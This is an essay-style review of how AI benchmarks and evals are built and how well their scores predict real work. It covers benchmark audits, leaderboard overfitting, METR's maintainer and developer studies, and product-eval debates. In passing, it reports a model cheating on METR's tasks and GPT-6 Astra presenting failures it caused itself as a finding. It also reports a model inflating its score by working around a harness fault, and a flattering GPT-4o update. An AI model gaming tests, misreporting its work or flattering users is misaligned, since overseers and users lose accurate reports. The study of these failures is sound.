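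This reasoning assumes that a useful item must be hard for experts, which isn't always so. Humanity's First Exam separated the leading models with questions that most people can answer, partly by requiring a right answer every time. Benchmark builders may therefore get more information from inexpensive questions by scoring them more strictly, at least until developers fix the weaknesses those questions expose too.

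Organisations that compare models keep replacing their tests. Artificial Analysis launched the fourth version of its general Intelligence Index in January 2026 and had revised it three times by the end of October. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, which it considered saturated, and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. The October version raised that share to 60%.

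In the October version of the index, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Developers of open-weight models may have relied more on practising for public tests, but the new index also contains harder and different tasks, which alone could have widened the gap. Readers can't tell from the totals which explanation is right, and shouldn't treat a change of index as a change in the models. Replacing the index often keeps the ranking useful but makes year-to-year progress harder to follow, so Artificial Analysis has started a separate index to track it.

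### Scores that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't inspect secret test items, so Esposito and Zhang suggest that owners publish how they write, check, score and retire them. Artificial Analysis does much of this for AA-Briefcase, its private test of office work, by publishing the prompts, the grading method and a sample dataset. Buyers still have to trust the company about the rest, and private evaluators may have their own commercial interests.

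Scores from a developer's own secret test deserve less trust, because the developer writes the test, runs it and profits from the result. Ganhotra, who writes about coding agents, gives three examples from 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The company gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the benchmark's contents or how it had checked them. Anthropic published results from an internal coding evaluation that compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, advertised a new model with scores on its own CursorBench.

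Such tests may still be good, because a developer knows where its earlier models failed. But outsiders can't distinguish a careful test from one that unfairly favors the developer's model. A developer with several internal benchmarks can also choose which to announce, just as it can choose among 27 versions of a model.

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and internal benchmarks. The trail would include the audit results, hidden requirements, leak checks and second score mentioned earlier, as well as a statement of how much uncertainty remains. Anyone who published the score would have to publish the trail with it.

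Some of this information already exists, but readers often don't get it in a usable form. OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken but didn't identify the broken items, so nobody could use its labels to recalculate a score. Its GPT-5.5 announcement did include a note on the SWE-Bench Pro result about evidence of memorization. Ganhotra complains that developers know enough to add such notes but still advertise the scores.

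An audit would probably be a modest expense for a large developer. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took engineers 404 hours for 731 items, or 33 minutes each, which comes to about $40,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Screening the items with models first would add a few hundred dollars at the prices reported for similar work. Checking for leaks and undisclosed help takes more judgement. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two researchers independently made 117 judgements about nine set-ups on one leaderboard and agreed on only 90 (76.9%) before discussing the rest. Audits also need repeating as software changes, which would be a much heavier burden for a university group that maintains a free benchmark.

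A detailed record can damage the benchmark it describes, because developers can train for the exact hidden requirements it lists. The owner of a private benchmark could instead publish the number of faults of each kind and let an independent auditor see the items. Ganhotra's list also omits the number of model versions a developer tried before choosing one. Without that number, a developer could publish a perfectly audited score that was still the luckiest result from 27 versions.

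### Why rankings can survive bad practice

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who wrote the book on benchmarks mentioned earlier, partly defends the system. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake is reusing the test questions. Statistics textbooks tell researchers to use test data once, after making all their choices, but machine-learning researchers check their progress on the same test for years.

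In theory, a contestant could use repeated submissions to raise their score without knowing any answers. If they submit 400 random answer sheets in a contest with 10,000 true-or-false questions, each sheet will score about 50%, and the best will score around 51.5% by luck. They can reach about 56% by reversing the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then answering each question by majority vote among the 400 sheets. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the gain from picking the best sheet grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, while the gain from combining them grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is much faster. Avrim Blum and Hardt described this attack in *The Ladder* (2015). Their remedy is a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, so the contestant can't learn from small, lucky gains.

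Scores in real competitions have been much more reliable than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared contestants' scores on two sets of data in more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants had tested their work repeatedly on the first set, while the organisers had used the second only once, for the final ranking. The researchers found little sign that contestants had tuned their systems to the first set.

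The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, about as much as the field had gained in five years. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old photographs corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had only been tuning their models to the old photographs, the later gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

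Hardt argues that a field can make progress with rankings alone. Researchers choosing which of two methods to build on don't need to know whether the better one is right 76% or 65% of the time. Terminal-Bench gives some support for this, since repairing its faulty items changed scores a lot but ranks very little. Rankings aren't enough for someone who needs the absolute number, such as a hospital deciding whether a system makes few enough mistakes to use. They also can't settle the order of models that are nearly tied, as most neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard were.

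The argument is weaker still for language models. ImageNet contestants generally trained on the same photographs, so a better score usually meant a better method. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include far more test-like tasks than others do. These tasks needn't include leaked questions or even semantic duplicates, and Hardt doesn't regard training on them as cheating. But if one model was trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions and another wasn't, the first may rank higher only because of that training.

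Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt tested this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, so much of the apparent progress had come from preparation for the test.

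As a remedy, Hardt proposes that evaluators do what that experiment did and give all models the same practice before comparing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and colleagues did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, and the rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better afterwards.

The method measures how good a model could become at a task, so it suits researchers and companies that plan to train a model further. It is less informative for customers who will use a model as sold. Evaluators also need permission and enough computing power to train every model in the comparison, and developers of leading commercial models rarely let outsiders train them freely.

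## Benchmark scores and performance in real work

Even a benchmark with sound questions, accurate grading and no leaks may be a poor guide to how useful a system is at work. Every SWE-bench item includes a description of the problem and tests that determine whether a patch is right. A programmer with a real bug may first have to ask the user what went wrong, or persuade a colleague that it needs fixing. Projects also have standards that bug reports don't mention, such as how to name things and how much code to change at once. But real work is easier in one respect, because a programmer can show someone a draft and correct whatever that person dislikes, while most benchmarks grade the model's first submission.

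The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. To measure the gap, someone has to judge the same work by both the test's standards and those of real use.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. It paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review patches as if deciding whether to merge them. They reviewed 296 patches by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests had rejected any acceptable patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes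 that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

METR used the human fixes to check the reviewers, because maintainers differ in taste. These four accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which their own projects had once merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

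After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. The models had passed the tests on about 56% of the items, so by these averages the maintainers would have rejected about 43% of the passing patches, or 63% without the adjustment.

The adjustment is the least certain step because it rests on only 47 patches. The 68% baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. A true baseline of 55% would put the gap at about 18 points, and one of 81% would put it at about 30, so the gap is real but its size is approximate. The models' scores still fell by about half when METR counted every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the gap didn't depend on maintainers being strict about minor problems.

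When maintainers rejected a patch, their main reason was that it didn't fix the bug properly, that it broke other code, or that it worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. How often they gave each reason varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that hadn't solved the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. Only the complaints about quality concern unstated standards. Better tests could catch patches that pass without fixing the bug.

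Some of the conditions favoured the models. For example, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what models can do, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The study tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24 points should not be subtracted from a current model's score.

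There is also no good evidence that the gap between the automated score and the adjusted merge rate is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

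A patch that needs rework can still save time, so the merge rate alone doesn't show how much a model helps. METR had tested this directly in early 2025, in a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval, 2% to 39%). The leading models of the time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so anyone predicting the trial's result from benchmark scores would probably have expected a speedup.

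That slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The intervals around both estimates include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

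METR doesn't trust these figures, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so the true time saving is probably larger than measured. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much more.

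Methods that are easier to run than trials give larger estimates of how much AI helps. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, since people may give an agent jobs they would never have done themselves, and these count as time saved. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had judged their own speed.

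The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November that avoids the problem of held-back tasks by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with none. It also covers a single task with an easily measured goal. But it is direct evidence that an improvement between two models can carry over to people who work with them.

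Faster coding may not mean more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. People still have to decide what to build and then review and test the code, and these steps may now take most of the time.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research also rely on benchmarks. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic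 in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

### Tests built from paid work

Another way to narrow the gap is to build a test from jobs that clients have paid for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring, but with the stone cut differently. Human reviewers compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

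The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. The top score thus rose from six of the 240 projects to 38. The Fable 5 score has a margin of error of about 4.6 points from chance alone, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

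The rise came partly from better models and partly from a better set-up. The new agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the others, because it costs more to run. The critic gives the agents some of the feedback that METR's models lacked, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results.

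Human review is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an agent that opened the files and judged them. It adjusted the judge's threshold on four older models until their combined score matched the human figure of 3.3%. Then it ran the judge on newer models:

| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

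The automated judge ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave the newer models roughly two or three times the scores that people gave them. For a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice its flaws, and today's AI agents are still poor at using such programs. A grader tuned on weak systems can therefore fail on stronger ones that are better at producing work that looks finished.

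OpenAI's GDPval also uses tasks from professionals, and its makers likewise don't regard their automated grader as a full substitute for experts. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval selects fields by their share of the economy, while AI's effects are concentrated in a few. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for following the most advanced models, which are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. But it would be a poor guide for an estate agent, and neither approach is right for every buyer.

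Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It marked the results against the standards it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

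Few benchmarks test for the kind of errors the models made. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read, while a human designer's version was simple.

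A model can score 65% and still produce no usable work, because a client needs every important requirement met at once. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each. It will meet all ten only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). With a 65% chance on each, it would meet all ten in about one job in 75. The last few points matter far more than the first 65, so a model's usefulness can jump when its score has barely moved. Epoch AI has already seen this happen once, with a basic chart-making task. It removed the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

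Because finished tasks are removed, the test will always consist of work that models can't yet do, and its average will understate how much they can do. Eleven tasks from one institute are also a small sample of office work. Still, the result held up in November, when Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and none met the employee standard.

### Measuring ability in human hours

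METR's time horizon, which cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made so hard to estimate, is an attempt to express test results in units of human work. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If the model's horizon is $h$, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

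which is 50% when $t=h$. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the length of task that models completed 80% of the time was about a fifth of their 50% horizon, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. If the same curve held further out, a model with a ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of anyone's job. The people it times are new to the project, its tasks are much tidier than most work, and models do worse on messy ones. Estimates depend on the choice of tasks as well. When METR (2026) changed the set in January, the time in which horizons had doubled since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The Center for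 AI Safety found that the measure didn't work at all on the Remote Labor Index, where agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Transcribing music is quick for a professional and still beyond the models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticism of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks but said that much more work was needed.

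### Scores that are too low, and what they still track

Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is, either because the tests reject good work or because the set-up limits what the system can do. In its main comparison, METR assumes that the tests on SWE-bench Verified never reject a patch a maintainer would accept. METR checked 27 items and found one such case, but with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. If it were close to 18%, part of the gap between scores and merge decisions would disappear, because some of the patches that failed the tests would have been good enough to merge.

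Scores on the Remote Labor Index are low for a different reason. The AI must produce finished work without human help, while most people who use AI steer and correct it. A designer might save hours by starting from an AI-generated ring model that no client would accept as it is. An automation rate of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean AI is useless on the other 84% of projects.

Over longer periods and larger differences, benchmark scores and useful work have moved in the same direction. The three newest models on the Remote Labor Index all beat every older one. In METR's study, maintainers' acceptance of patches rose with the automated scores, though more slowly. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch AI's test of real tasks, were also at or near the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Benchmark scores would therefore have helped someone predict which models would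 do best at Epoch AI's own jobs, but not that all the work would need correction.

A combined score can also hide the difference a buyer cares about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that looked only at the total would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for its purposes, as far as benchmarks can tell.

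### From flawed tests to absent ability

Some critics go beyond the evaluation gap and argue that flawed benchmarks undermine claims of machine ability in general. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith use this argument to defend their earlier thesis that machines can never match general human intelligence.

The thesis rests on the distinction between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, since $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$, but a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, since $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.95$. They hold that human life and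 thought are non-ergodic in a far more complicated way, so past data is never an adequate sample of what comes next. A model trained on such data may therefore not cope with new situations, however well it does on a test.

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith often point to rising benchmark scores, but Landgrebe and Smith reply that the scores can't support the critics' argument. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, signs of leaked answers, private testing on Chatbot Arena and the habit of treating the score as the goal. They add that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they acknowledge that harder tasks explain some of the drop.

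This is largely right as a criticism of careless claims, but two of the examples don't support it well. Most of the faults that OpenAI's audit found lower a model's score, so they are no reason to think the model is less able than it looks. The 23% figure was also long out of date by October, and Claude Opus 5 went on to solve nearly all of the repaired version.

Evidence from outside benchmarks is a stronger test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In 2026 AI helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with a part in solving some of them. An open problem has no known answer that could leak and no answer key that could contain errors, and mathematicians or a proof-checking program can examine every step of the result. This rules out the main explanations that Landgrebe and Smith offer for high scores. The results also count against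 their prediction that models will fail on text unlike anything in their training data.

They can reasonably answer that mathematics has explicit rules, while their thesis concerns open-ended situations without them, so a proof can't refute it. Solved problems are also a selected sample, since developers announce successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. A few proofs therefore show that models can solve such problems, but not how often they do.

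Landgrebe and Smith write that the faults in SWE-bench Verified show only that the test can't establish the ability it is meant to measure, not that models lack it. They add that the audits supply no empirical case against general intelligence, and their argument doesn't need one. In a footnote, they concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully, which fits what METR's maintainers found.

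Conversely, a brilliant result does not show that a model will work dependably. GPT-6 Astra helped with the open problems, but at Epoch AI it set its own answer limit too low and reported the consequences as a discovery.

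## The dispute over evals in building models and products

Developers have to make most of their decisions before they can see how a system performs in real work. They choose training data before the model exists, and they rewrite a product's instructions before any customer has tried the new version. Evals give them an early estimate of that performance. Researchers use evals to compare small training runs, and product teams use them to decide what to release and to catch changes that make something worse. The dispute is mostly about products, where some builders consider evals essential and others think they waste time.

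### Choosing training data with small models

Training a full-sized model on every candidate set of data would cost far too much, so researchers usually train small models and assume that the data that works best for them will also work best for a large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this assumption at Ai2 by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that worked better for small models also worked better for the largest ones. With 150-million-parameter models, it did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and these models took roughly 2% of the computing needed for the largest. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did better with the same amount of computing.

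The 80% comes from the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much better guides than others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of the difference with two quantities. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of the models in the comparison. The noise is how much one model's score wobbles over the last few saved copies from its training run, when the model itself is hardly changing. Dividing each by an average score puts tests with different scales on the same footing:

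$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{s\,/\,\bar m_{\text{run}}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the final score of model $j$, $\bar m$ is the average final score over all the models, $s$ is the standard deviation of a single model's last few scores, and $\bar m_{\text{run}}$ is the average of those last few scores. Neither signal nor noise predicted much alone, since a test's scores can be widely spread across models and still be too erratic to rank them. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models' results predicted the right winner.

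Mathematics tests did worst. Small models can hardly solve any of the problems, so their scores are all close to zero whatever data they learned from. Heineman and colleagues got much better results by ignoring whether the model solved the problem and measuring how improbable it found the correct answer:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

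A lower number is better. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters picked the same winner as models with 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Using the ordinary score | Using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89% | 92% |
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 74% | 96% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 46% | 77% |

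Some of this improvement comes from changing the target. Heineman and colleagues used the same measure for small and large models, so the 90% for MATH refers to predicting which large model would assign higher probability to the correct solutions, which isn't quite the same as solving more problems. But Magnusson and colleagues kept ordinary accuracy as the target for the large models, and the small models' probabilities still predicted it at least as well as their accuracy did.

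A longer test isn't always a better guide. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects identified the right winner 2.6 percentage points more often than using the full set. Heineman and colleagues suspect faulty questions are partly why, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many known errors are among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, so this is weak evidence.

The rankings in both studies stop at 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Small runs may be less reliable for predicting how the largest models perform.

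### From reading outputs to writing checks

A product team usually starts with a model that someone else has trained, and its questions are narrower than the model developer's. If a shop's AI assistant can cancel orders, the shop needs to know whether the assistant picks the right order and waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer, which no public benchmark covers.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar have taught a method for answering such questions to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Their *AI Evals* describes how someone who knows the customers first collects about 100 varied traces, which are complete records of what the system did in response to a request, and notes what went wrong in each. They review at least the first 30 without a model's help, because its suggestions could influence their judgement. Then they sort the notes into named kinds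 of failure and count how many fall into each. They stop reading when new traces no longer change the list of failure kinds.

Many failures can be fixed without an eval. For example, an assistant may write long answers because nobody asked it for short ones, and the team can fix this by adding the instruction. If a failure persists, the team writes a pass-or-fail check, which can be a few lines of code if a simple rule can detect the failure. Husain and Shankar reserve model graders for failures that take judgement to detect, because each grader needs 100 to 200 examples labelled by an expert, as well as regular upkeep.

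Someone who knows the subject can often find a rule where an engineer would use a model. In *Eval Theatre*, a post on a product-management blog, Steve (2026) describes an AI coach that Teresa Torres built for people learning to interview customers. The coach sometimes suggested vague questions, such as one about a typical morning. Torres knew that vague questions nearly always contain a word like "usually" or "typically", and a short program that looked for those words caught almost everything a human reviewer did.

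Before trusting a model grader, the team compares its judgments with human labels. It puts 10–20% of the labelled examples in the grader's instructions, uses 40–45% to improve those instructions, and keeps the rest for one final test. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) advises measuring how many of the real failures the grader finds and how many of the answers it flags are real failures, and warns against relying on overall accuracy. If 5% of answers are bad, a grader that passes everything is 95% accurate but finds no failures. The final test is also small, so a grader that finds 36 of 40 failures could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

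People often discover what they want only by reading a model's answers, even though writing the criteria first would be quicker. A support assistant might follow the refund policy exactly and still be infuriating to deal with. Husain and Shankar therefore generally advise against writing evals before building a feature, except to check a fixed rule such as never mentioning a competitor.

In their own projects, they spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. Much of that time went on finding out what was broken, which a team without evals would also have to do, so only part of it was extra work.

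Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which is enough early on because each change tends to have a large effect. The guide separates capability evals, made of tasks the agent mostly fails, from regression evals, made of tasks it already does well. The score on a regression eval should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has broken. As the agent improves, the team moves tasks from the capability set to the regression set. Evals also help when a new model comes out, since a team that has them can find out in days whether to switch, while others face weeks of testing.

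Unlike Husain and Shankar, Anthropic recommends writing evals for planned features before agents can handle them. This disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic often builds features it expects to work only with models a few months away, so it knows which tasks those models will need to do. A company whose customers can ask an assistant anything has much less idea of what will go wrong.

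Anthropic, Husain and Shankar all tell teams to read the records behind a score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, who was about to report a large gain for a newer model. The transcripts showed that the newer model tended to limit how many results its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

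### The case for judgement and daily use

Alex Reibman runs AgentOps, a startup that raised money to sell evals. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, Reibman argues that most AI teams need only logging, quality assurance and taste. Companies that sell evals offer ready-made scores for qualities such as correctness or toxicity, but they can't know what makes a particular product good. Reibman expects that even experienced video editors hired to rate an AI's edits would all disagree about what quality means.

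Much of this is an argument against buying evals. Reibman describes a consumer-goods company that wanted to survey simulated customers instead of real ones. To test the simulation, AgentOps' approach was to ask both groups the same questions, such as how they felt about coconut chocolate, and compare the answers with a standard statistical test. Reibman calls this an eval, and it is a good one, but it didn't need special software. A friend at an AI voice company gave Reibman another reason not to buy evals, saying they were too central to the product to leave to a vendor.

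Husain and Shankar would agree with much of that. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), they complain that eval tools lead teams to use generic scores before anyone has looked at the data. But Husain also lists logging traces and calling them "evals" as a common mistake. A log records what happened, but someone still has to judge whether it was good.

Other critics pointed to coding agents, especially Claude Code, as products that had succeeded without evals. *Are evals dead?*, by Chaves, gives four reasons why these agents' example may not suit everyone. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on code, but most subjects lack such checks. A general coding agent doesn't depend on knowledge of one company's business. Programmers review the agent's work and complain loudly when it's bad, and most of its mistakes are easy to undo.

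The Claude Code team relied heavily on its own staff at first but has since added more evals. Willison (2026) interviewed two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Shihipar said that when the team introduced some of its early tools, it had fewer evals and judged the tools mostly by using them. The team now runs a large set of evals before adopting a new model. It is also writing evals for model habits that annoy people, such as telling users it's time to go to sleep. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for its automated code reviewer.

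New features still go to Anthropic's employees first, and must reach a set level of use and retention among them before release. Wu also said the team isn't completely confident that a change to Claude Code's instructions improves the results. Claude Code was the favourite example of a product without evals but came to have thousands of them, though this doesn't prove that the team should have written them sooner.

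Some critics prefer A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares what they do. The company doesn't have to guess what a good answer looks like, because the test measures outcomes such as whether users finish their task. However, an A/B test takes days or weeks, and some customers get the worse version. Chaves recommends A/B tests for products that have plenty of traffic and whose mistakes do little harm.

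Steve's complaint in August 2026 was about teams that already had evals. Many had a suite of tests that had never caught anything and a score that had crept from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what either number meant. This is an impression from a summer's reading, and nobody surveyed the teams. Steve suggests four questions that would expose such a suite:

- If the team deliberately puts back a fault it has already fixed, does the score fall?
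- Has anyone compared the model grader with human judgements?
- Did someone who knows the subject help to design the tests?
- Which decision did the results last change?

### When the tests looked fine

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had generally done well on evals, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the evals and A/B tests over the testers.

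The episode counts against A/B tests as much as evals, since people may enjoy flattery in a short trial and choose the version that serves them worse. It's also easy to give the testers too much credit in hindsight. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, notes that models that feel odd are common during development, and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. A company that held back every such model might release very little.

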